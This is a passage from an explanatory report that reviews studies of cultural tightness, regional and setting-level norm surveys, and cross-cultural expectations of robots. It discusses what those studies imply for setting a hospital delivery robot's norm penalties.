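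That correction may also explain why the preprint's result conflicts with the 2011 study, which reported a correlation of 0.55 between tightness and situational constraint. In the preprint's reanalysis of the same raw data, without the correction, the correlation between perceived tightness and norm strictness was 0.05. But Gelfand and her co-authors had said that uncorrected answers gave much the same results, which contradicts the preprint unless the two analyses calculated constraint differently.

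Both figures may be biased. The correction can inflate the correlation. Without it, people who tick high numbers throughout will rate their country as tight and most behaviour as appropriate, which lowers the correlation. The true figure could well lie between the two. A designer should not assume that people who call their country tight also judge behaviour strictly.

The reanalysis supports Minkov and colleagues on the causes of tightness. Perceived tightness correlates at −0.04 with both child mortality and the historical prevalence of disease, while norm strictness correlates with them at 0.65 and 0.64. The questionnaire does better on the consequences of tightness. In the preprint, societies with higher perceived tightness had lower homicide and obesity rates and fewer deaths from COVID-19, so the six statements seem to measure something real about a society, even if it isn't how strictly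 people judge behaviour.

Gelfand and her colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Treviño and colleagues or to Minkov and colleagues. Their existing defence is that the 2011 scores agreed with Triandis's ratings and with unobtrusive evidence such as the accuracy of public clocks. National self-stereotypes would not make clocks more accurate, but Triandis's ratings could reflect the same national reputations as the respondents' answers. Individualism and tightness had a correlation of −0.47 in 2011, which means they share about 22% of their variance, so tightness could well be a separate dimension.

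### Comparing averages across cultures

Suppose "strongly disapprove" sounds harsher in Japanese than in English. A Japanese and an American respondent who see the same amount of disapproval around them might then give different answers, and part of the gap between their countries' scores would come from the translation. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire works in the same way for every group. Psychologists usually test it in three steps:

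- The same statements belong together in every group.
- Each statement is equally closely related to the underlying trait.
- People with the same level of the trait give the same answer on average.

By the usual standard, researchers may compare group averages only if the questionnaire passes all three steps. Without the freedom statement, the Estonian scale passed across the two survey years and the two languages, and failed only for the oldest respondents in 2002. Treviño and colleagues' results suggest that it might not pass the first step across their six countries.

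*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that this standard is usually wrong for comparing societies. Psychologists developed invariance tests largely to select students and employees fairly, and for that purpose cultural differences in how people answer are a bias to remove. In a study of culture, those differences may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. The article recommends checking instead whether national averages correlate with outside facts as theory predicts. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a reply, agrees that researchers should stop requiring invariance before comparing societies but questions whether such correlations are an adequate substitute.

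If this argument is right, a failed invariance test counts less against tightness scores. The argument is less useful against their other problems, because the recommended alternative is to check outside correlations, which Treviño and colleagues found to be mixed and Minkov and colleagues found to be mostly weak. A manufacturer that makes one hospital's robot stricter than another's because of the gap between two scores is also making a decision about particular places, which is closer to selecting employees than to comparing societies. It then matters a great deal whether the gap comes from the norms or from the scale's wording.

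### Whether the scores predict conformity

Later studies have used the scores to predict how countries and their people behave. Gelfand's team found fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths in tight countries during the first months of the pandemic. According to the University of Maryland's *'Tight' cultures had fewer cases, deaths from COVID-19, new Gelfand research shows*, the result held after the team adjusted for wealth, inequality, age, government efficiency and other factors. Wilson and Calanchini (2026) report that people in tighter nations are less extraverted and less creative, and argue that tightness is a simple way to predict many psychological differences. Neither result shows that people in tight countries follow a given norm more closely.

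Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, tested this more directly with 16,089 people in 42 countries. Some participants read that more and more people were worried about climate change and acting on it. Others saw a flyer that said most people were reducing their carbon footprint and invited the reader to join in. A third group guessed how many people in their country or region considered climate change an emergency, then learned the actual figure. The control group read a passage from Dickens.

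The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a post, and effort on a tedious number-sorting task that funded tree planting. They expected all three messages to work better in tight countries. Of the 12 combinations of message and outcome, one showed a significant difference in that direction and two showed significant differences in the opposite direction. None of the three differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

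The messages had little effect in most countries, so there was not much conformity for tightness to amplify. Reading about other people's views on the climate is also very different from having a porter shout at you. But the sample was large, and an alternative measure of tightness, based on how much people's values and behaviour vary, supported the prediction no better. A manufacturer should not count on people in a tight country conforming more to whatever norm they hear about.

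### A school and an office in the same country

Suppose a school and an insurance office in Madrid buy the same robot. Based on teachers' answers, its penalties for breaking social norms might need to be multiplied by 1.4, while business people's answers might leave them unchanged. If the robot used a national average of 1.2, it would be too lax in the school and too strict in the office. These figures are invented, but a national average hides this kind of difference whenever groups within a country disagree.

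Agreement between the teachers and the business people would not solve the problem either, because both groups would be rating Spain as a whole. None of the six statements covers whether a robot may enter a classroom during a lesson or pass between two people talking in an office. Gelfand herself says in Scientific American's *A Powerful Force That Shapes All of our Decisions* that organisations, social classes and even households differ in tightness.

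A designer could change the wording from "in this country" to "in this school", much as the longer questionnaire tested in China asks people about their own lives. The answers would then concern the right place, but they would still mix force, agreement, prevalence and punishment. The designer would have to ask about each of these separately, and about particular norms, before using the answers to set the robot's strictness.

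## Scores for states and provinces, and the case of the robotics industry

A designer who finds national tightness scores too coarse could use scores for smaller areas. Researchers have published scores for the 50 US states and for 31 Chinese provinces, so a manufacturer with customers in Mississippi and California could make the Mississippi robot stricter. The two sets come from very different kinds of data, though, and neither has scores for areas smaller than a state or province.

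### Nine statistics about American states

*Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states* (Harrington and Gelfand, 2014) scores each state by combining nine public statistics, rather than by asking people how strict the norms are. Four concern punishment: whether schools may hit pupils, what share of pupils they hit, how often the state executed people between 1976 and 2011, and how severe its marijuana penalties are. Two concern permissiveness: how many counties ban the sale of alcohol, and whether same-sex couples can enter a civil union. Two more measure religious observance, and the last is the share of the population that is foreign, which counts towards looseness.

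For each statistic, Harrington and Gelfand worked out how many standard deviations a state lies from the average state, with positive values for tightness. In effect, the score is

score = 50 + 20 × (average of the nine values)

Mississippi is the tightest state at 78.9, about 1.4 standard deviations above the average state across the nine statistics. California is the loosest at 27.4, about 1.1 below. The index is scaled so that the average state scores 50, so it compares American states only with each other and can't show whether Mississippi is tighter than Singapore.

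The South averages 63 for tightness, the Midwest 51, the West 40 and the Northeast 39. Region accounts for 64% of the variance between states. The American respondents in the 33-nation study lived in Virginia, Maryland and Washington DC. Virginia (57.4) and Maryland (45.5) lie on either side of the average, which is mildly reassuring about the American score in that study.

An index of this kind avoids some of the questionnaire's problems, because statistics such as the number of executions aren't affected by a state's reputation or its residents' habit of ticking high numbers. The nine statistics are also fairly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha = 0.84).

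But the index includes statistics on executions, drug sentences and the beating of pupils, which legislatures, courts and school boards decide on. None of its nine statistics measures how strongly people demand that others keep quiet in a corridor, whether they agree that the norm applies, or whether they obey it. If the manufacturer used the index, its Mississippi robot would be stricter partly because schools there are allowed to hit children, which has no obvious connection with warning tones at night.

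The index also overlaps with politics, correlating at 0.72 with conservatism and at 0.64 with the 2012 vote for Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate. Harrington and Gelfand reply that conservatism is a set of personal beliefs, while tightness is a social reality outside any one person. The distinction is reasonable, but an index that includes marijuana penalties and same-sex unions will tend to rise with conservatism whatever everyday norms are like. Some of the evidence for the index's validity is also partly circular, because it correlates at 0.81 with residents' wish for more constraint on behaviour, which includes opposition to same-sex marriage.

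Laws can also change faster than manners. After same-sex marriage became legal in every state in 2015, one of the nine statistics quickly stopped differing between states, but hospitals' norms about noise did not change as a result.

Some of the other evidence is better. In the 38 states with data, residents of tighter states considered immoral and deviant acts more harmful to society (a correlation of 0.52), and in 48 states they described themselves as more cautious (0.61). So the index probably reflects something about people's attitudes, though only indirectly.

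### How much people differ within a state

A questionnaire can measure differences within a state, which an index with one value per state cannot. For *Gender bias in cultural tightness across the 50 US states*, Qin, Chua and colleagues (2023) surveyed 15,425 people, about 309 per state, through a website for small paid tasks. They adapted the six statements from the 33-nation study to ask how much more norms constrain women than men in the respondent's state.

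Only 5% of the variance in individual answers lies between states, compared with 13% between nations for general tightness. On the six-point scale, the state averages have a standard deviation of 0.19, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 among individuals within a state. With 309 people per state, the averages are reliable (0.94), but with ten people per state, their reliability would be only about 0.34, compared with 0.60 for ten people per nation.

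These figures concern the gap between the sexes, and general tightness may vary more from state to state. Still, they suggest that states differ less than nations do, so a designer working at the state level will need more respondents per place to detect the differences.

The survey also suggests that one place can be tight for some people and looser for others, a problem that scores for smaller areas would not solve. Respondents reported on average that norms bind women somewhat more than men. Utah is almost exactly average on the general index, yet it is among the ten states with the largest gap between women and men. It is unclear whether a robot, which is neither, should get the latitude given to women or to men. Hospitals have a similar problem with rank, since a consultant can probably get away with more noise than a visitor.

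### The Chinese provinces

In *Mapping cultural tightness and its links to innovation, urbanization, and happiness*, Chua, Huang and Jin (2019) surveyed 11,662 people in 31 Chinese provinces over three years, about 376 per province. Respondents rated statements like those in the 33-nation study. Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong scored as tighter than Guizhou, Hunan and Chongqing.

As in the 33-nation study, tighter provinces had faced more threats and had more constraints in daily life. But in other respects they look nothing like tight American states:

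| | Tight US states | Tight Chinese provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Town or country | more rural | more urban |
| Wealth | more poverty | stronger economic growth |
| Gender equality | lower | higher |
| Happiness | lower | higher |
| Innovation | fewer patents | fewer radical innovations, more incremental ones |

The last row is based on about 3.85 million Chinese patents granted between 1990 and 2013. An incremental innovation improves something that already exists, while a radical one introduces something fundamentally new.

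Tightness might work differently in the two countries, but it seems to me at least as likely that the American statistics and the Chinese questionnaire measure different things under the same name. Until someone applies one method to both countries, a designer should not treat a "tight state" and a "tight province" as equivalent.

One of the contrasts may be an artefact of wealth. In *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide*, Talhelm and English (2020) reanalysed the Chinese answers and found that richer provinces are tighter. Among equally rich provinces, the more urban ones are looser, as in the United States. However, wealth and urbanisation correlate at 0.89 across the 31 provinces, so their effects are hard to separate. Talhelm and English call provinces coarse units and ask for data on counties.

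The best reason for wanting a finer map than a national one comes from China's rice and wheat provinces. Rice farmers had to share irrigation channels and exchange labour, which required firm norms, whereas wheat farmers could manage more independently. Along the border between the two crops, ten neighbouring provinces share a government and a language but differ in farming. Rice takes up 60% of farmland in Jiangsu but only 2% in neighbouring Shandong. The provinces with more rice had tighter norms, and the difference was as large along the border as across China as a whole, so a single national score would miss it.

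### Why tight places have more factory robots

China had 392 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 285 in the United States and 98 in the United Kingdom, according to figures cited by Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions*. Psychologists usually expect people in tight cultures, such as China's, to resist new technology because adopting it involves change and risk. Guan and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of nested levels, in which a country contains regions and a region contains domains such as industries. Each can be tight or loose, so a loose industry can exist in a tight province of a tight country.

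A domain's tightness can be defined as the extent to which it has explicit or implicit rules about which behaviour is desirable. China, for instance, regulates films and social media more strictly than e-commerce. In the generally loose United States, manufacturers have tighter personnel policies than high-tech companies.

The theory assumes that people everywhere have the same potential to innovate. A loose country and a tight country might each have 100 engineers who want to try something new. If ten industries in the loose country allow it, each gets ten engineers. If only two industries in the tight country allow it, each gets fifty. Guan and colleagues take robotics to be one of the few loose industries in tight places, so they predict more robots there.

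To test this, they combined existing tightness scores with robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The data cover 32 countries and territories from 1993 to 2022, the US states from 1998 and the Chinese provinces from 2008. Density is the number of robots per 10,000 people in the labour force, and growth is the yearly change in that number. The coefficients below give the rise in density or growth, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in tightness. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship.

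| | No controls | Adjusted for GDP per head | Also for unemployment and collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, density | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.28 (0.03) | 0.28 (0.06) |
| Countries, growth | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.14) |
| US states, density | 0.13 (0.008) | 0.11 (0.045) | 0.12 (0.01) |
| US states, growth | 0.18 (0.007) | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.14 (0.03) |
| Chinese provinces, density | 0.20 (<0.001) | 0.27 (<0.001) | 0.23 (<0.001) |
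| Chinese provinces, growth | 0.20 (0.002) | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.002) |

All 18 coefficients are positive. The evidence is weakest for countries, where only two of the six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The country data include over 900 yearly observations, but each country has a single tightness score, so there are effectively only 32 cases for culture. Guan and colleagues also report that adding further controls, including spending on education and research, left the results much the same.

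Guan and colleagues then predicted that the difference between tight and loose provinces in China would be larger than the difference between tight and loose states in the United States. Without controls, the data showed no significant sign of this (p = 0.37 for density and 0.84 for growth). The predicted effect appeared after they adjusted for GDP per head and for the different pace of robot adoption in the two countries, then weakened to about p = 0.10 with the remaining controls. They argue that the adjustments are necessary and count the prediction as confirmed. I would not put much weight on this result, because with only two countries, any difference between them could produce it. Tightness was also measured differently, with a questionnaire in China and from laws and statistics in the United States.

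### Whether robotics is a loose domain

The theory depends on robotics having few rules, but Guan and colleagues did not measure this. They inferred it from the industry's rapid growth and from the state of AI regulation. Of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, for example, 88% appeared after 2016. But guidelines on AI have little to do with a welding arm in a car plant, and factory robots have had safety standards for decades.

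Robotics is also a doubtful choice of domain. The counts are of robots in use, most of which are in factories. The people who decide to install them work in manufacturing, which Guan and colleagues themselves give as an example of a tight domain in the United States. Harrington and Gelfand likewise cite research showing that blue-collar workers have less discretion than white-collar workers.

Guan and colleagues also checked the theory against finance, which they regard as a tight industry. Banks in tight countries had lower ratios of capital and liquid reserves to assets, which the researchers interpret as less innovation. But these ratios measure a bank's buffer against losses, and a bank with a small buffer can be very inventive, as the years before 2008 showed, so the check gives the theory little support.

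The data for states and provinces have a more basic problem. The Federation publishes counts only for whole countries, so Guan and colleagues estimated each region's robots from the national count in seven broad industries, including manufacturing, and the region's employment in them. For example, one state might have 8% of its workers in manufacturing and another, with an equally large workforce, might have 16%. If nearly all robots are in factories, the second state gets about twice the estimated density, even if its factories use no more robots per worker than the first state's.

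Tight American states have more blue-collar workers relative to white-collar ones (tightness correlates at −0.47 with the white-collar ratio). They could therefore show a higher robot density because more of their people work in factories, and none of the controls rules this out. The estimates correlate at 0.83 with another set of state figures and at 0.88 with another set for China, but these correlations are independent confirmation only if the other figures came from actual counts.

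The national counts don't have this flaw, though countries with large car and electronics industries will still have more robots whatever their culture. Government policy is another possible explanation. *The spread of technological innovations* (2022), which models how new technology catches on, points out that the Chinese government has long made innovation a priority. Where people conform strongly to authority, that priority spreads quickly. Chua and colleagues similarly attributed the incremental patents to a "norm of innovation" in tight provinces.

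The policy account is nearly the opposite of what Guan and colleagues propose, which is that people adopt robots because nobody restricts them. In the policy account, people adopt robots because the authorities want them to. Both accounts predict more robots in tight places, so the coefficients don't show which is right. A better test would measure the tightness of many industries, some with government backing and some without, and compare innovation across them.

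Even if the theory is right, it only explains how many robots factories buy, and these include machines such as welding arms that work behind fences, away from people. It provides no evidence about how a robot should behave around people, or whether people in tight places want it to follow norms more strictly.

### What a smaller region adds

The idea of nested levels doesn't depend on the robot data. Harrington and Gelfand expect loose communities in tight states, perhaps New Orleans, and tight communities in loose states, perhaps California's Orange County. Masuda, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Culture and Business*, apply the tight-loose distinction to companies and mention a comparison of two American ones, Amazon and the grocery chain Whole Foods.

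A simple way to put this together is to write the tightness of one setting as a sum:

setting = country's average + region's difference + domain's difference + the setting's own difference

A national score gives the first term and a good regional score adds the second. Over many settings this should reduce the error, provided that the score measures what the designer needs. In a single case it can make the error larger. Suppose a ward in San Francisco belongs to a state that is 1.1 points looser than the national average, but hospitals are 0.8 points tighter than other places and this ward is 0.6 points tighter than other hospital wards. The ward is then 0.3 points tighter than the national average. A designer who used the national score would be wrong by 0.3, and one who switched to the Californian score would be wrong by 1.4. (The numbers are invented.)

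A finer map helps most where regions differ a lot from each other but the places within each one are similar. Counties would be better than provinces, but a county still contains places as different as an intensive care unit and a gift shop. For research on innovation, Guan and colleagues suggest treating an organisation as the top level and its departments as the level below, though they have not tried it. In a hospital, this would mean separate scores for the emergency department, the pharmacy and the wards, where the robot works.

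## The 90-society survey of everyday behaviour in ten settings

Scoring an emergency department, a pharmacy and a ward separately is worth the effort only if places differ from each other at least as much as countries do. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) found that places differed far more in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, probably the largest survey of everyday norms so far. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to eat, argue, sing or flirt in places such as a library, a bus and a funeral. Eriksson was also the lead author of the 57-country survey of tightness, but here he and his colleagues analysed ratings of particular behaviours, not opinions about a whole country.

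### How ratings become a norm

The survey covers 15 behaviours. Twelve come from the 33-nation study, and the researchers added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The ten settings are a funeral, a job interview, a library, a workplace, a restaurant, a public park, a pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. They do not include the doctor's office, which was the closest setting to a hospital in the 33-nation study.

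Participants rated combinations of behaviour and setting on the same 1-to-6 scale as in the 33-nation study. Rating all 150 combinations would have tired them, so each person rated a random selection, about 33 on average. The researchers subtracted 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, from each rating so that negative numbers mean inappropriate and positive ones appropriate. Suppose four people in one society rate eating in a library 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their ratings become −2.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, and the average, −1.25, is that society's norm for eating in a library. The average across societies is the global norm.

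In the real data, an average of about 54 people rated each norm in each society, but the number ranges from 1 to 217. A single rating gives one person's opinion and can hardly establish a society's norm.

This kind of average combines how strongly people feel about a behaviour with how much they agree. A norm near zero could mean that nobody minds the behaviour, or that half the people find it outrageous and the other half find it fine. The ratings also don't measure punishment. Eriksson and colleagues note that societies differ in how much they confront, ostracise and gossip about offenders, and that nobody yet knows how this varies across everyday behaviours and settings.

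The participants were young, with an average age of 27, and 58% were women. At least 55% were students, and student status is unknown for another fifth. Hospital patients are mostly much older, and their ideas about noise may well differ from a student's. The researchers recruited people by email, social media and survey organisations, and nearly everyone answered online. Only 61% of participants passed the attention checks, and the rate varied widely between societies, but the main results stayed much the same when those who failed were excluded.

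Eriksson and colleagues compared their samples with representative surveys. Average attitudes to abortion, divorce and homosexuality correlated at 0.72 with the representative figures, and religious belief at 0.81. These correlations suggest that the samples rank societies on moral values much as representative surveys do, but they don't test whether students and pensioners agree about everyday behaviour such as using headphones on a bus.

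### Settings compared with societies

People everywhere find it inappropriate to listen to headphones at a funeral and appropriate to do so while walking down the street, an example that Eriksson gives in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025). The charts in the article show the rough size of such differences on the five-point range from −2.5 to 2.5:

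- The global averages of the 15 behaviours, from shouting to talking, span about 2.5 points.
- In a particular setting, a behaviour's rating can fall almost two points below its own average or rise almost one point above it.
- The overall averages of the 71 societies in the main analysis span about 1.5 points, from the strictest to the most permissive.

The last figure compares the two most extreme of 71 societies, so a manufacturer's two customers will usually be much closer together than that.

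Exact values for two societies come from the Estonian and Greek averages that Realo and colleagues published, on the original scale from 1 to 6, where higher means more permissive:

| | Library | Party | Difference between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 3.42 | 4.20 | 0.78 |
| Greece | 2.43 | 3.97 | 1.54 |
| Difference between countries | 0.99 | 0.23 | |

Greece is stricter than Estonia about both libraries and parties, but a Greek party is still more permissive than an Estonian library. A designer who knew only the countries would wrongly expect the party to be stricter. Society can also matter more than setting, since the gap between Estonian and Greek libraries (0.99) is larger than the gap between a library and a party in Estonia (0.78).

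Realo and colleagues published a table of 30 averages, one for each of 15 settings in Estonia and Greece. The type of setting accounts for 91% of the variance among them and the country for 6%. The remaining 3% comes from settings where the two countries differ by more or less than usual. The country's share would be larger for two countries further apart than Estonia and Greece, but it would have to grow a great deal to rival the setting's share.

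Realo and colleagues expected Greeks and Estonians to differ most in places with a hierarchy, because Greeks accept unequal power more readily. The answers mostly fit this. The gap is almost as large in the classroom (0.89) as at the workplace, and arguing contributes most to it in both places. Estonians count arguing among the most appropriate things to do in a classroom, while Greeks expect pupils not to contradict the teacher. But the largest gap is in the library, which is not obviously more hierarchical than a job interview, where the gap is less than half as large.

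The two countries hardly differ at the doctor's office. Realo and colleagues suggest this is because a consultation follows a fixed sequence of steps everywhere, which leaves little room for national custom. If so, the same could hold for other medical routines, and the country would matter less in a hospital than in most places. However, one setting in two countries is weak evidence for this.

### Why permissive societies are stricter about some behaviour

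To explain the remaining differences between societies, Eriksson and colleagues gave participants nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. People who prefer to protect individuals, even at the expense of loyalty, authority or purity, score high on what the researchers call individualistic morality. Society averages range from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and societies with higher averages tend to be more permissive overall (a correlation of about 0.75).

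Participants also chose whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour in a given setting would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. They saw kissing in a job interview as mainly vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper in the cinema as lacking in sense. Societies with high and low individualistic morality agreed closely on these reasons, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96.

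The behaviour itself explains 91% of the variation in vulgarity but only 40% of the variation in inconsiderateness, which depends much more on the place. For example, talking disturbs people in a cinema but not in a park.

The two halves of the study fit together in a statistical model. For each extra point of individualistic morality, a society's rating of a behaviour in a setting changes by about

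0.28 + 0.04·V − 0.09·G − 0.10·H − 0.07·S

V is how vulgar the behaviour is, and G is how inconsiderate it is generally. H is how much more inconsiderate it is in this setting than elsewhere, and S is how much less sense it makes here than elsewhere. All four appear to be in standard deviations, judging by the ratio between the model's raw and standardised coefficients, and zero means average.

For an average behaviour, the predicted appropriateness rating rises by 0.28 for each additional point of individualistic morality. Sweden scores 3.2 points above Ethiopia on this measure, so the model predicts that Swedes will rate such a behaviour about 0.9 points more appropriate. The difference is slightly larger for vulgar behaviours and smaller for inconsiderate ones. If a behaviour is inconsiderate enough, the model predicts that Swedes will rate it less appropriate than Ethiopians do. This reversal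 occurs once H exceeds 2.8 if everything else is average, or 1.9 if the behaviour is also somewhat inconsiderate in general (G = 1).

Most norms therefore follow a society's overall permissiveness, though some only weakly. The minority that reverse this pattern are norms against disturbing other people in a place where it matters. For example, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies with stricter norms about talking in the cinema have looser ones about laughing in the park.

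A hospital has many norms of this sort. For example, a warning tone outside patients' rooms at night is clearly inconsiderate because of where and when it sounds. Suppose G is 1 and H is 2.5. Each extra point of individualistic morality then lowers the rating by 0.06, so the model predicts that Swedes will judge the tone about 0.2 points more harshly than Ethiopians. A prediction based on overall permissiveness would have been that Swedes would be 0.9 points more lenient.

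The error could change what the robot does. If its designer cuts all penalties for breaking social norms by a fifth because a society is permissive, the penalty for sounding the tone falls from 0.6 to 0.48, which is below the 0.5 penalty for being late. The robot used to wait behind the visitors, but now it sounds its tone, even though people in this society may object to the noise more than people elsewhere. (The penalties and the values of G and H are invented.) No single multiplier can avoid this mistake, because the robot needs a looser setting for one norm and a stricter one for another in the same society.

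The pattern held when Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for national wealth, and when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring and linguistically related societies, as Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson had recommended. The effect of lacking sense nearly disappeared when they controlled for how common each behaviour is. People in individualistic societies seem to judge uncommon behaviour more harshly, whatever the reason for it. That could matter for robots, which are still uncommon in most corridors, but the survey covered only human behaviour.

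### The ecological fallacy

A designer who concludes that a library in Athens must be strict because Greece is strict commits the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of a particular member. Here the group is the country, and the members are its settings and individual norms.

Greece is stricter than Estonia, but the Greek setting has the more permissive average in 81 of the 225 possible pairs of one Greek and one Estonian setting (36%). For example, a Greek restaurant (3.39) is about as permissive as an Estonian classroom (3.37), and a Greek cinema (2.87) is about as permissive as an Estonian doctor's office (2.86).

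The designer does better by comparing countries within the same setting. Greeks gave the lower average in all 15 settings, although the differences on the pavement and at the doctor's office could be due to chance. Knowing the country therefore helps somewhat once the type of setting is known, but it is a poor guide to the size of the difference, which is nine times as large in the library as at the doctor's office.

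A national average is acceptable as a first guess when no other information is available, but it is a mistake to keep relying on it when somebody could go to the ward and ask.

The same fallacy can also arise when inferring specific behaviours from how permissive a setting is. Estonians and Greeks find the pavement almost equally permissive, yet it was one of the two settings where observers in Tallinn and Athens recorded significantly different behaviour. The Greeks ate, smoked and read newspapers more, and the Estonians talked and laughed more. A robot given only the fact that the two pavements are almost equally permissive would have very little information about how people behave on either.

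### What changed in twenty years

A score can also be wrong because it is old. For 12 behaviours in ten settings, Eriksson and colleagues could compare their own ratings, collected in 2023 and 2024, with those of the 33-nation study. They had data from both periods for 26 societies, and their main analysis covers 22 of these. Here are the average changes in rating, across all ten settings:

| Behaviour | Average change | Spread across societies (SD) | Societies where the rating rose |
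|---|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 0.32 | 18% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 0.33 | 14% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 0.39 | 41% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 0.31 | 46% |
| Cursing | 0.09 | 0.34 | 59% |
| Eating | 0.28 | 0.23 | 86% |
| Listening to headphones | 0.48 | 0.21 | 96% |
| Crying | 0.56 | 0.36 | 100% |

Overall, norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points, and people mostly find the same things inappropriate as they did twenty years ago. This overall figure combines larger changes in opposite directions. People have become more tolerant of crying, eating and using headphones, and less tolerant of flirting and arguing.

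Norms against inconsiderate behaviour in general became stricter, as Eriksson and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted more tolerance of vulgarity, but found less. They suggest that people now see vulgar behaviour as inconsiderate too, because it offends others. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. With only two points in time, the data also can't show whether the changes were gradual or sudden, for instance during the pandemic.

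This is partly reassuring for anyone using the national scores from 2000 to 2003. The overall change was tiny, and if every country had become more permissive by the same amount, their ranking would be unchanged.

Old ratings are less reliable for individual norms, because societies changed by different amounts. For arguing, the standard deviation of these changes is 0.33, so a typical society's rating moved by about a third of a point relative to the others, which is not much smaller than the average gap between Estonia and Greece. Part of this movement must come from differences between the two rounds of participants, since the researchers adjusted only for age and sex. Even so, an old rating of a single norm in a single country could easily be wrong by enough to matter.

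Designers who have only old norms to work from should assume that those norms are more likely to be too lax about noise than too strict. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) had Americans rate 37 behaviours and compared the ratings, where they could, with those given by students fifty years earlier. Behaviour that is loud, aggressive or takes up space had become less appropriate. This matters for delivery robots, which take up space in corridors and are often loud. The evidence from the 22 societies is weaker, since ratings of laughing fell in most of them but ratings of talking and singing hardly changed.

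### How to measure one setting

The method behind both surveys works just as well for a single corridor, and it needs no national score. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Define the setting narrowly. The corridor outside the patients' rooms at night and the same corridor at noon are two settings, because the same tone may be acceptable in one and not in the other.

2. List the behaviours. About a dozen should come from the published surveys, so that the ward can be compared with other places. The rest should be things the robot might do, such as sounding its tone, waiting in a doorway or passing between two people who are talking. Price and Bouffard found their behaviours by having students keep a diary for a day, and nurses could do the same. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova dropped any behaviour that was ambiguous or too similar to another.

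3. Have staff, patients and visitors rate each behaviour from 1 to 6, and keep the groups' answers apart. If the list is long, each person can rate a random part of it. It also helps to ask why someone might disapprove, because a behaviour that people call inconsiderate is likely to need separate treatment in each setting.

4. Average the ratings of each behaviour and look at how far they spread. If the porters rate blocking the large lift at 1 and the visitors rate it at 5, the average of 3 describes nobody.

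5. Calculate the setting's constraint by subtracting its average over the shared behaviours from 7. If that average is 2.4 on the ward at night and 4.1 in the hospital café, the constraint is 4.6 and 2.9. The figure means little by itself, so the designer needs at least two settings and the same behaviours in each.

6. Ask about the setting directly. The 33-nation survey put four such questions to its respondents, among them how far a setting has clear rules about appropriate behaviour and how far it requires people to watch what they do. Across the 15 settings, the answers agreed closely with the constraint calculated from the behaviours. If they disagree on a ward, the list of behaviours has probably missed something that people there care about.

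7. Watch what people do. Realo and colleagues compared ratings with observed behaviour in six settings in each country, and the correlations ranged from 0.38 in an Estonian park to 0.86 at a Greek funeral. Ratings therefore give only a rough idea of prevalence. Greeks and Estonians found crying at a funeral equally appropriate, for example, but the observers saw more of it in Athens.

The constraint figure is useful for comparing places and deciding where a robot needs the most careful preparation, but the designer should build the norm base from the averages for single behaviours. Subtracting 3.5 from a rating and dividing by 2.5 gives a number between −1 and +1, the range that the Brown group uses for force. A rating of 2.0 for sounding the tone at night becomes −0.6, a fairly strong prohibition if the ratings do not vary too much.

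The conversion fails for positive numbers. People may rate reading a newspaper in the park as extremely appropriate, but nobody is obliged to do it, so any rating above 3.5 should count only as permission, with a force of 0. To learn about a duty, the designer has to ask about neglecting it. Everyone would rate "stopping at the disinfection mat" highly, so that rating would be uninformative. The designer would learn how much the staff think stopping matters from their rating of "walking past the mat without stopping".

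## What people in China, Japan and the United States expect of robots

Tightness scores measure what people demand of other people, but staff and patients on a ward may not expect a delivery robot to behave as a porter would. Two studies give a first check on whether the scores apply to robots, each by comparing a country that scored as tight in 2011 (China or Japan) with the looser United States. Both were published before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used a machine that could follow a conversation, so opinions may have changed since.

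### Household robots in China and the United States

*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 435 people in China and 301 in the United States about what a household robot should do when norms conflict. In one of the 15 scenarios, the robot overhears that a dinner guest is allergic to something in the dish. It can interrupt to warn everyone, tell only its owner, or keep quiet to be polite. Respondents rated each option from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers varied the details at random, so some people read about a mild allergy and others about a severe one.

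They published results for the six scenarios they found most informative, which may exaggerate how much the countries differ. These are the ten options for which they give both countries' averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| What the robot does | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the right in a hallway, to obey social rules | 3.34 (1.62) | 2.65 (1.65) |
| Moves left to accommodate an oncoming person | 4.64 (1.52) | 5.61 (1.54) |
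| Judges an outfit honestly | 4.69 (1.53) | 5.40 (1.60) |
| Judges an outfit tactfully | 5.14 (1.57) | 3.94 (2.00) |
| Enters the bathroom at once in an emergency | 4.56 (1.96) | 5.35 (1.86) |
| Knocks first, even in an emergency | 4.79 (1.77) | 4.32 (2.00) |
| Keeps quiet about a guest's allergy | 4.21 (1.87) | 1.66 (0.98) |
| Interrupts to warn everyone about the allergy | 3.56 (1.75) | 4.49 (2.03) |
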